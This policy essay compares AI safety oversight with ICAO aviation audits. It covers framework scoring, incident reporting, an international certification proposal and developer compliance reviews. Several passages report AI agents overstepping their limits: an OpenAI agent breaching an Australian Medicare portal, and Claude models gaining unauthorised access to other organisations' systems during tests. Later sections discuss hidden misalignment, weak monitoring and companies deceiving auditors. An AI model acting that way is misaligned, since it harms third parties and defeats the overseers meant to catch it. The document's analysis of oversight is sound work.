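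Stelling and colleagues rated the promises in 12 published frameworks, but not whether companies kept them. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the frameworks are weak partly because companies haven't adopted what their competitors already promise.

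Many of the low scores reflect vague wording, which would also be an auditor's biggest problem. Most developers set thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, without defining "meaningful". None set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as the maximum share of bypass attempts that may succeed. OpenAI defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research more exactly, as a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Auditors would know what to measure, although they might disagree on what counts as a generation.

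The newest of the three is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Anthropic received a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The table compares the three sets of results for the companies that appear in at least two of them.

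| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 (%) | Content of safety framework, 2025 (%) | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 33 | C |
| Anthropic | 80 | 34 | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77 | 20 | C |
| Microsoft | 73 | 18 | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67 | 18 | Not graded |
| Meta | 67 | 21 | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50 | 16 | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43 | 8 | Not graded |
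| xAI | Not a signatory | 16 | F |

The same developer can look good or poor depending on what is assessed. Google has published much of what the White House asked for, but its framework contains few firm commitments. The index covers much more than compliance. A developer could keep every promise it has made and still lose marks, because the indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and whether it completed the institute's own questionnaire.

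None of the three can serve as a compliance score like the one ICAO calculates for a state. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they inflate some scores by giving companies that make no image or audio models full marks for watermarking such content. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, scored 11 out of 30, including four points for watermarking. ICAO would mark the four watermarking questions not applicable and exclude them, giving Palantir 7 out of 26, or 27% instead of 37%.

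### "Not done" and "not disclosed"

A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they did not find enough public evidence. They point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. Meta's zero for weight security therefore does not show that Meta left its weights unguarded. It may have protected them well and said nothing, perhaps because a detailed description would help a thief.

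ICAO also fails a state that cannot produce evidence. But its auditors ask for the evidence first, and the state can show them unpublished files. If the state still has nothing to show, it probably did not do the work. Researchers who can only read a company's website can't conclude the same about the company, because it may have evidence it hasn't published.

Public scoring can also give developers too much credit. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume that companies' official reports are truthful, so a developer that described a test it never ran would get credit for it. The institute does not grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Commitments to protect weights from theft are therefore among the hardest for outsiders to check.

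Outsiders can establish that a developer broke a promise to publish something, because failing to publish it is the breach. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, then released its model Grok 4 without the customary document reporting them. Stelling and colleagues also name six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so, among them Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The July 2026 index still recommends that both publish a full framework.

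Most safety promises concern work inside the company. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) write that even a developer's own directors and employees may not know whether it follows its framework. More openness would help, but Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. When public information can't settle whether a developer has complied, a reviewer needs access to non-public evidence.

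### A developer that rewrote its standard

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version that does not include any commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The previous version already contained a narrower exception. If a competitor had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk it added "would be small".

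A pause by one company does not stop the others, and the company that pauses may lose its influence over how they behave. But if every developer sets its safeguards by looking at the others, all of their safeguards can weaken without anyone breaking a promise. Google DeepMind and Meta also measure risk partly against what competitors' models can do. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they endorse the option of a joint pause, provided that leading companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. That would require a way to check that the others had stopped.

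The change also shows how little a compliance check can mean when the company under review writes the standard. If an auditor had found in January 2026 that Anthropic kept training more capable models without the safeguards its policy required, that would have shown a breach of its promise to pause. By March, the same finding would no longer have shown such a breach. Anthropic could have complied fully in both months even though it promised less in March.

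Anthropic at least published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues found less explanation from other companies. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and removed specific capability thresholds from its draft. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Google DeepMind's framework once gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research. The next version mentioned only a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Such edits may reflect what a company has learned, but outsiders can't tell unless the company gives its reasons.

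### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

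New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in Illinois if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law was in force in June. California's law was in force and set a 15-day deadline, but it probably did not apply, because it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if this causes death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law had not covered another OpenAI hack either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

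A broader definition alone would not have ensured that Australia was told, because reports under SB 53 go to a California emergency office that has no duty to forward them to Australia. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, but a breach with minor effects might not meet that test. The deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time than one that notices at once.

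Aviation relies less on operators to report their own accidents. A crash is hard to hide from the country where it happens, and Annex 13 requires that country to notify the others involved, including those where the aircraft was registered and designed. When an AI agent breaks into a database, the developer may be the only one who can tell what happened, and it has an interest in not reporting it. An auditor could compare a developer's internal records of such incidents with the reports it sent to governments, but only if the developer keeps the records and lets the auditor read them.

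### The nearest thing to a notified difference

When a state departs from an ICAO Standard, it must notify ICAO. The closest counterpart in AI is a legal duty to publish and justify changes to a framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that signed the EU code must include with each update a log of what they changed and why. If these rules had applied to xAI and Google DeepMind when they revised their frameworks in 2025, outsiders could have examined the companies' reasons for the changes instead of having to compare the versions line by line.

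A developer that justifies a change to its own standard still alters the standard, whereas a state that notifies ICAO of a difference leaves ICAO's standard unchanged. The United States declined to follow ICAO's rule on dangerous goods, but the rule stayed in Annex 18 and anyone could compare American practice with it. If a developer lowers a threshold and explains why, the lower threshold becomes the standard, and the next audit will show no gap. To preserve the comparison, someone would have to keep the old version as a reference or write a common standard that developers could not edit.

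A developer can also choose which document the duty covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law. Stelling and colleagues consider it less comprehensive than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge to pause. Anthropic explained the change anyway, but a less forthcoming company could keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the state enforces and drop them without giving a reason.

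Nobody has to act on a change that a developer publishes, either. The developer just posts its justification on its website. ICAO, by contrast, must pass each difference on to every other member state, and a country may refuse entry to an aircraft whose certificate records that it falls short of an international standard. The European rules are also stronger than the developers' practice, and in one respect stronger than ICAO's, because a developer that stays outside the code must satisfy the Commission that its alternative is adequate, whereas ICAO cannot reject a difference.

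The largest gap is in disclosing departures in practice. A country must notify ICAO when its practice departs from a Standard, even if its written rules match. A developer that stops following its framework without revising it has no change to publish. The three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but a company that has skipped a promised test can avoid making one by not mentioning the test.

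## Auditing the states that regulate AI

A developer that stops following its framework is unlikely to report itself, so someone else has to check. Trager and colleagues would have national regulators check developers and a new International AI Organization (IAIO) check the regulators, as ICAO checks aviation authorities. They also draw on the International Maritime Organization, which audits how states regulate shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses states' controls on money laundering.

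### How certification would work

The IAIO would develop minimum standards with companies and national regulators. It would then certify each jurisdiction that had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. ICAO publishes a score and lets other governments decide how to respond, whereas the IAIO would have to decide whether a jurisdiction passes.

The proposal would cover civilian AI but not systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies do most of the leading work and that arms control is slow. Leaving out military systems probably makes an agreement easier to reach, but a certified country could still have a dangerous military project.

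In the version they sketch, every certified country would require three kinds of licence.

| Licence for | Suggested threshold | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10²⁴ computing operations | Tell the regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware; have the risks evaluated; follow the regulator's rules on access and on copying the weights |
| A company | Trains models above a set amount of computing | Show that its systems are secure, follow guidance on sharing models, and document its past compliance |
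| A data centre | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | Refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects, account for its chips, protect models from attack, and report customers who train frontier models |

The data-centre licence matters most for catching a company that never applied for the other two. The company would still need many chips, and a data-centre operator that rented them to it would risk losing its own licence.

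The suggested threshold for models is a hundred times lower than the 10²⁶ operations in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Any fixed threshold goes out of date. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) estimate in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust it.

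Small countries may not be able to afford a regulator that understands frontier AI. The IAIO could monitor companies itself when their home state asks, while the state imposes any penalties. This would cost less than building an agency from nothing, and other countries might trust the result more. But the IAIO would then certify a country based partly on its own inspectors' work, so someone else should audit that part.

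Like ICAO, the IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Its members would pass domestic laws that ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

A country can benefit from such a system while leaving others to enforce it. In 2022, for example, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan let in Russian aircraft whose certificates had been suspended. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. They accept that this would be harder to launch, and that one large market leaving could lead others to drop the bans.

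The scheme could start without every state. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could found the organisation and use their trade rules to draw in the rest.

### Keeping secrets with the home regulator

The main argument for auditing states rather than companies is that it better protects developers' secrets. International inspectors who examined the most advanced developers would learn about their algorithms and training methods, and the inspectors' computers would hold data that someone could steal. Trager and colleagues think such inspections would probably cause leaks. Under their plan, the home regulator acts as a "firewall" between the company and the IAIO.

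Some secrets could still get out through the standards. To set a computing threshold well, the IAIO needs to know how efficiently the best developers train their models. A company that had learned to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power would not want its rivals to find out. Trager and colleagues reply that a regulator can estimate efficiency from the computing power used and the model's test scores, without learning the method.

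Where that is not enough, they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq, the agency began to consider intelligence from member states. It restricted this material to a few staff, made them sign non-disclosure agreements, and let governments brief its head in private. A state could also recommend an AI standard without explaining the technical basis for it, though other states would then have less reason to adopt it. Trager and colleagues concede that such procedures probably won't solve the problem completely.

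If the IAIO's auditors read regulators' files, as ICAO's do, secrets about frontier models would still leave the country. The file on such a model would cover the training procedure, data and hardware, because the licence requires the company to submit them. Without access to these files, however, foreign auditors could judge only the laws, staffing and manuals, which is where states already score best in aviation.

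A partial solution is to let auditors read the regulator's files in its own office, with the training methods blacked out. The files could still show that a test took place, which version of the model was tested, and who approved the result. Auditors could then catch a regulator that issues licences without looking at the evidence, but they could not tell whether the regulator had understood it, as the FAA failed to do with the Boeing 737 MAX.

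### ICAO's eight elements applied to AI

ICAO's eight critical elements apply to an AI regulator with few changes. The table lists a question that IAIO auditors might ask about each element. The last column shows an invented country's scores on a 100-question audit, with the questions divided among the elements in roughly ICAO's proportions.

| Critical element | Question for an AI regulator | Satisfactory marks |
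|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | Does the law let the regulator enter a developer's premises, demand records and stop a release? | 4 of 4 |
| 2. Operating regulations | Do the rules state which models need a licence and which tests they must undergo? | 13 of 14 |
| 3. State system and functions | Does the regulator have enough money and staff, and independence from the developers? | 8 of 9 |
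| 4. Qualified personnel | Can its inspectors rerun a safety test and tell whether the developer ran it properly? | 5 of 6 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Does it have a written method for reviewing test results, and secure computers to do it on? | 14 of 16 |
| 6. Licensing and approval | Do the files show that it reviewed the evidence before it licensed each model? | 24 of 30 |
| 7. Surveillance | Does it go back to check modified models, and models that only the developer's staff use? | 3 of 14 |
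| 8. Resolution of safety issues | When a developer has skipped a test, does the regulator make it run the test by a deadline? | 1 of 7 |

The country scores 72%, slightly above the world average in aviation. If the IAIO certified every country that reached 70%, this one would pass. But its regulator reviews models carefully before licensing them and then rarely reviews them again. If a developer got a licence in January and retrained the model in March, making it much better at designing toxins, the regulator would probably not find out.

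This doesn't show in the average because 49 of the questions concern setting up the system, and the country gets 44 of them right. On the 51 questions about using the system it scores 55%, and on surveillance alone 21%. An IAIO that required at least 60% on every element would refuse the certificate. The IAIO could also copy FATF, which checks separately whether a country's system achieves 11 defined outcomes. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to do something similar. For this country, one outcome might be that developers test modified models before anyone uses them.

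The pass mark would be contentious wherever the IAIO set it. Trager and colleagues write at one point that the organisation would certify states in "full compliance" with its standards. Even the United States fell short of full compliance in 2007, when ICAO gave it 91%. A lower pass mark would be more realistic, but countries just below it would dispute every question, because their trade would depend on the result. States have less reason to dispute ICAO's marks, because a low score doesn't automatically lead to a trade ban.

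### The regulators there are to audit

Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that states with advanced AI industries would start to regulate them. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, Congress has still not passed a law creating a federal AI regulator. The federal government relies partly on an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

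*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US bills that would give an international auditor more to examine. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in which of the eight elements they would fill.

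- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave a large gap under operating regulations. Independent organisations would verify what developers do.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to the model licence that Trager and colleagues propose. It also relies on independent organisations for testing.
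- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest on surveillance. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The act is also the only one of the three bills with a formal Republican sponsor. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the original FRONTIER Act had support from both parties when its sponsors introduced it in July. However, the Republican who co-led that version has not signed on to the revised one. AI bills have also tended to stall. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of those 11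 bills had reached a vote of the full House.

The European Union already has a regulator, the Commission's AI Office, and a law with binding duties for developers. The IAIO could treat the Union as one jurisdiction, since the Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models directly. Auditors today would still find mostly laws and procedures, because the Commission's enforcement powers are too new for the office to have many records of inspections and corrected faults.

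Britain's AI Security Institute has staff who can test frontier models, but Britain has no dedicated AI law that would make developers submit to testing. The government wants an international agreement before it legislates, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On ICAO's audit questions, Britain might do well on qualified personnel and badly on primary legislation, an unusual combination in aviation.

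China has rules on generative AI services and on labelling synthetic content. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents them as part of an effort to establish labelling and safety assessments, and notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework also addresses loss of control. The report was led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the IAIO proposal. An auditor could examine these rules, but a rule about labelling synthetic video has little to do with whether a developer has tested its model for the ability to design a weapon. The IAIO would first have to get governments to agree on which dangers a regulator must cover.

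### A few countries matter most

Nearly every country has airlines or airports to supervise, so we can learn something about flying in general from ICAO's global average. An average for AI regulators would not be very informative. If the United States and China scored zero and the other 191 members of ICAO scored 100%, the average would be 99%.

Private investment gives a rough idea of how unevenly the AI industry is spread across countries. In 2022, according to figures reproduced by Trager and colleagues, private investors put $47.4 billion into AI in the United States, $13.4 billion in China and $4.4 billion in Britain, which came third. The United States and China accounted for about 70% of the total for the 15 leading countries. An IAIO would do better to publish results country by country, and to audit the few countries with frontier developers far more often than ICAO audits any state.

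A regulator's records are easier to audit when it supervises few companies. The FAA oversees thousands of air operators, so ICAO's team can only sample its files. An AI regulator might license five or ten frontier developers, and auditors could look at the records for all of them. But auditing a regulator with five companies comes close to auditing the companies, and the argument that this arrangement protects their secrets gets weaker as the auditors read more.

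Other countries should be audited too, because a developer could move its training to a data centre in a country with no rules, and falling costs will let companies in more countries build models that are dangerous by today's standards. For now, most of the questions about model licences would not apply to a country without developers, so its audit could focus on data centres and whether it enforces the trade bans.

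### Shutting uncertified AI out of a market

A government can stop a foreign aircraft from landing, but its residents need only an internet connection to use a model that runs on a server in an uncertified country. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can copy the model without needing to buy it, so there may be no sale for a government to forbid.

The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would cover not only AI products such as chatbots but any goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains. If a carmaker had used an uncertified model to write its braking software, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the car, so the importer would need records from every supplier. Forestry auditors already trace certified wood from the forest to the shop in a similar way, but AI models would be harder to trace because they can be sent across borders as files.

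Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products, and say export controls will have to evolve to deal with this. They also mention techniques for marking who owns a digital file and showing whether anyone has tampered with it. These would help honest suppliers prove where their software came from, but would do less about suppliers who lie. A ban would probably work best against developers that sell subscriptions to large businesses, because a government can inspect and fine the customers, but it would hardly affect a person who downloads free model weights at home.

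The ban can also hurt the countries that impose it. When the FAA downgraded Thailand, American passengers lost very little. If the United States failed an IAIO audit, every certified country would have to cut its businesses off from American AI or break the rules. Making the ban a condition of certification pressures governments to impose it, but may also make them reluctant to fail an important supplier. The threat is therefore much more credible against a small country than against either of the two that matter most.

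Trade law is a smaller obstacle. Trager and colleagues argue that the main trade agreements allow measures to protect safety, health and essential security interests, as long as governments do not use them as disguised protection for their own companies.

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and only one owner can have each chip at a time. Ho and colleagues note that American, Japanese and Dutch export controls already restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls have been hard to enforce. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the American government of failing to enforce them, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm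 called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues reported that Huang said he had been unaware of it.

The World Internet Conference report goes further, arguing that export controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI, may weaken the countries that impose them, and make governments less willing to cooperate on safety. Many of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutions, which the controls are meant to hold back, so they have an interest in reaching that conclusion. Diverted chips also don't prove that the controls have failed, since China might have had many more chips without them. The point about cooperation is stronger, because a country that sees chip controls as an attempt to hold it back will not readily join an organisation that uses them as its main penalty.

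China might gain little by joining, either. Trager and colleagues write that certification would probably be necessary for receiving chips but not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. China could then reform its regulator, pass the audit and still get no chips, much as Russia could not have regained Western airspace by correcting its aircraft register. The threat of exclusion would work on China only if the other members promised some access to chips in return for passing.

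Some evidence suggests that trade penalties help in general. Trager and colleagues cite *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their economic and social aims. They also point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew enormously. Better aircraft may explain much of this fall, as with ICAO's own accident figures, and ICAO did not audit states for the first 50 of those 75 years.

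### Rivals and the auditor

China and the United States both accept ICAO's standards. Chinese law recognises foreign pilots' licences and airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. The major powers can agree on these standards because they want much the same thing from aviation. Trager and colleagues believe that the powers' interests diverge more over AI. Some governments might use the IAIO to learn what a rival's best companies can do, as states with less advanced nuclear industries are believed to have done with the IAEA.

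Borrowing auditors from governments, as ICAO does, would make this worse. An expert lent to the IAIO by the Chinese government might spend two weeks in the American regulator's offices and then go back to work in Beijing, and an American expert might do the same in China. Governments would probably demand a veto over who audits them. The IAIO could instead employ permanent staff, which would cost much more, and choose auditors from countries without frontier developers, if it could find enough who understood the subject.

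The composition of the board is another source of distrust. The IAEA guarantees seats to the ten countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, balanced by seats for countries that do not build AI but are affected by it. They leave open whether the IAIO should be a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private bodies. A private organisation could probably act faster, but many governments would see it as less legitimate.

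A country that distrusts the IAIO could also run its own checks on foreign regulators, as the FAA does in aviation. Trager and colleagues think this could be useful when a country has technical knowledge it will not share, but they warn that an IAIO certificate would be worth less if the strongest countries monitored companies abroad themselves.

Another option is a club of friendly countries that trust each other with more information. It could start sooner and set stricter standards. But a club without China would leave out one of the two most important countries, and Chinese developers would have little reason to follow rules their government didn't help write.

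Ho, Trager and colleagues are more cautious about monitoring than the IAIO proposal is. They describe four possible institutions: a panel to build scientific consensus, a joint programme for safety research, a partnership to spread access to AI, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which they liken to ICAO, the IAEA and FATF. The last would set standards, help countries apply them and "possibly" monitor compliance. They expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they add that the great powers may share an interest in the safety of advanced systems and that monitoring may be feasible among smaller rivals.

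This suggests agreeing on standards first and adding audits later. Rivals can agree on a standard without letting outsiders inspect their regulators, as ICAO's members did for half a century before mandatory audits began. The World Internet Conference report also recommends broad agreement, but with the United Nations at the centre of the system, so that countries without leading AI companies have a say. That would give the standards more legitimacy than a small group of countries could. It would also bring in many governments with no frontier developers to regulate, and could slow agreement between the few that have them.

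### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent current attempt at an agreement is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

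The third guardrail concerns checks on companies, but the announcement mentions no check on governments. If every G20 member signed the compact and only half made their developers comply, nobody would be responsible for reporting it. An ICAO-style audit would address this, but it would also make the compact harder for governments to sign.

Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute. This resembles the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to provide for countries that lack a capable regulator. But the institute belongs to one government, so while a small ally might welcome its help, China would be unlikely to let British officials test its companies' models.

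The G20 is a sensible place to start, because its members include the United States, China and the European Union. A deal there could cover most frontier developers without waiting for 193 countries. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China to take part, and Britain has no market large enough to make either join.

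The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The first standards therefore cannot yet specify which test results would show that a much more capable model is safe to release. They can still require developers to run tests, keep records and report incidents, and an auditor could check whether regulators enforce those duties.

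## Auditing developers directly

Even a conscientious regulator can miss what a company leaves out of its file, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. An independent body could instead examine the company itself. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues described how an outside reviewer could check whether a developer follows its safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. Homewood and colleagues call the exercise a review because the company volunteers for it. An audit usually checks compliance with a legal duty, follows a more formal procedure and gives more assurance.

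### A compliance review step by step

The company starts by choosing a reviewer. An accounting firm such as KPMG knows how to check whether a client followed a procedure, but its staff may not be able to tell a good test for biological weapons risk from a poor one. An evaluation firm such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has the opposite strengths. For all but the simplest reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest combining a large accounting firm with an evaluation firm or with experts on particular dangers.

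The reviewer then needs a text to check the company against, and the choice matters if the company has more than one framework. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic because the framework it wrote for California's law contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A reviewer who used only that document would have no binding provisions on internal use to check.

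Frameworks consist of prose, which a reviewer can apply as it stands or translate into "controls", specific things that the company either does or doesn't do. Suppose a framework says "we test every new model for biological risks before release". The controls might be:

- The company keeps a complete list of new models with their release dates.
- It has a test result for each model, dated before the release.
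- The version it tested is the version it released.
- A named person approved the release after seeing the result.

If the company tested a model on 1 March, retrained it on 10 March and released it on 20 March without another test, it would pass the second control and fail the third. But somebody has to write the controls, and a vague promise can be interpreted in several ways. A company that promises extra safeguards for models that give "meaningful uplift" to weapon builders could interpret "meaningful" leniently. It would be safer for the reviewer to define the term and publish the definition.

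Reviewers can also rate the maturity of the company's processes against a target level. This is more useful for judging whether the company is likely to keep its promises, but it is a weaker check on whether it kept a particular one.

The evidence ranges from organisation charts and internal reports to staff interviews and the company's code and monitoring systems. Documents alone are not enough, as a recent case shows. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left these filters off for conversations with contractors until April 2026. A reviewer who read only a description of the safeguards would probably have concluded that the filters were working. Records of which conversations the filters had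 checked would have shown that the contractors' were missing.

Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees sometimes use interviews to tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, though they warn that employees may also censor themselves. They also cite research that people tend to work better when they expect an audit.

After the review, the company decides how much to publish and whether to delay any work until it has fixed the problems. The table shows three packages that Homewood and colleagues suggest.

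| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is organised | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems |
| Method | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
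| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Delay after a failure | None | Some work, until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work, until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Under the minimalist package, a developer could break every promise in its framework and then truthfully announce that it had undergone an independent review, and the public would learn nothing about its compliance. The middle package is the minimum needed for outsiders to tell a company that passed from one that failed.

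### How far the auditor must trust the company

A reviewer who follows all these steps may still accept a false record. For example, a developer whose model fails a safety test could delete the result, run an easier test and file the passing result. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can give.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The auditor in this example would see a pass. At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. An auditor who interviewed the testers might hear about the first test, but a company that had prepared its staff and records could still hide it. At AAL-3, the auditor assumes even less. The auditor can rule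 out deception serious enough to matter only at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. They recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet, and wanted companies and governments to fund research and trials to make them feasible.

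The main difficulty is that auditors can rule out deception only if they know that nothing is missing, which can be hard even for the company to know. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

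Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review the flagged transcripts. An outside auditor would therefore also have to use AI. If the best tool were the audited company's own model, the auditor would be trusting Claude to report on itself.

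Anthropic found and disclosed the fourth incident itself. A dishonest company could have left those transcripts out, and an auditor would have noticed only with an independent record, perhaps of all the computing power the company had used. The episode is also evidence for outside reviews, since preparing for one turned up an incident that the company's own search had missed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

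The most informative outside checks of 2026 are METR's series of reviews at Anthropic. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk that its models might act against the company's intentions and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February. It argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from tests, that its training was unlikely to have produced severe hidden misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if something did go wrong.

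Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and less because of the safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

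The reviewers read an internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to non-public information, although a single review can't show how often such access changes a conclusion.

The review was also relatively lightweight, according to Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions. METR assessed whether Anthropic was right about the risk, not whether the company had followed its framework, so this was not a compliance review.

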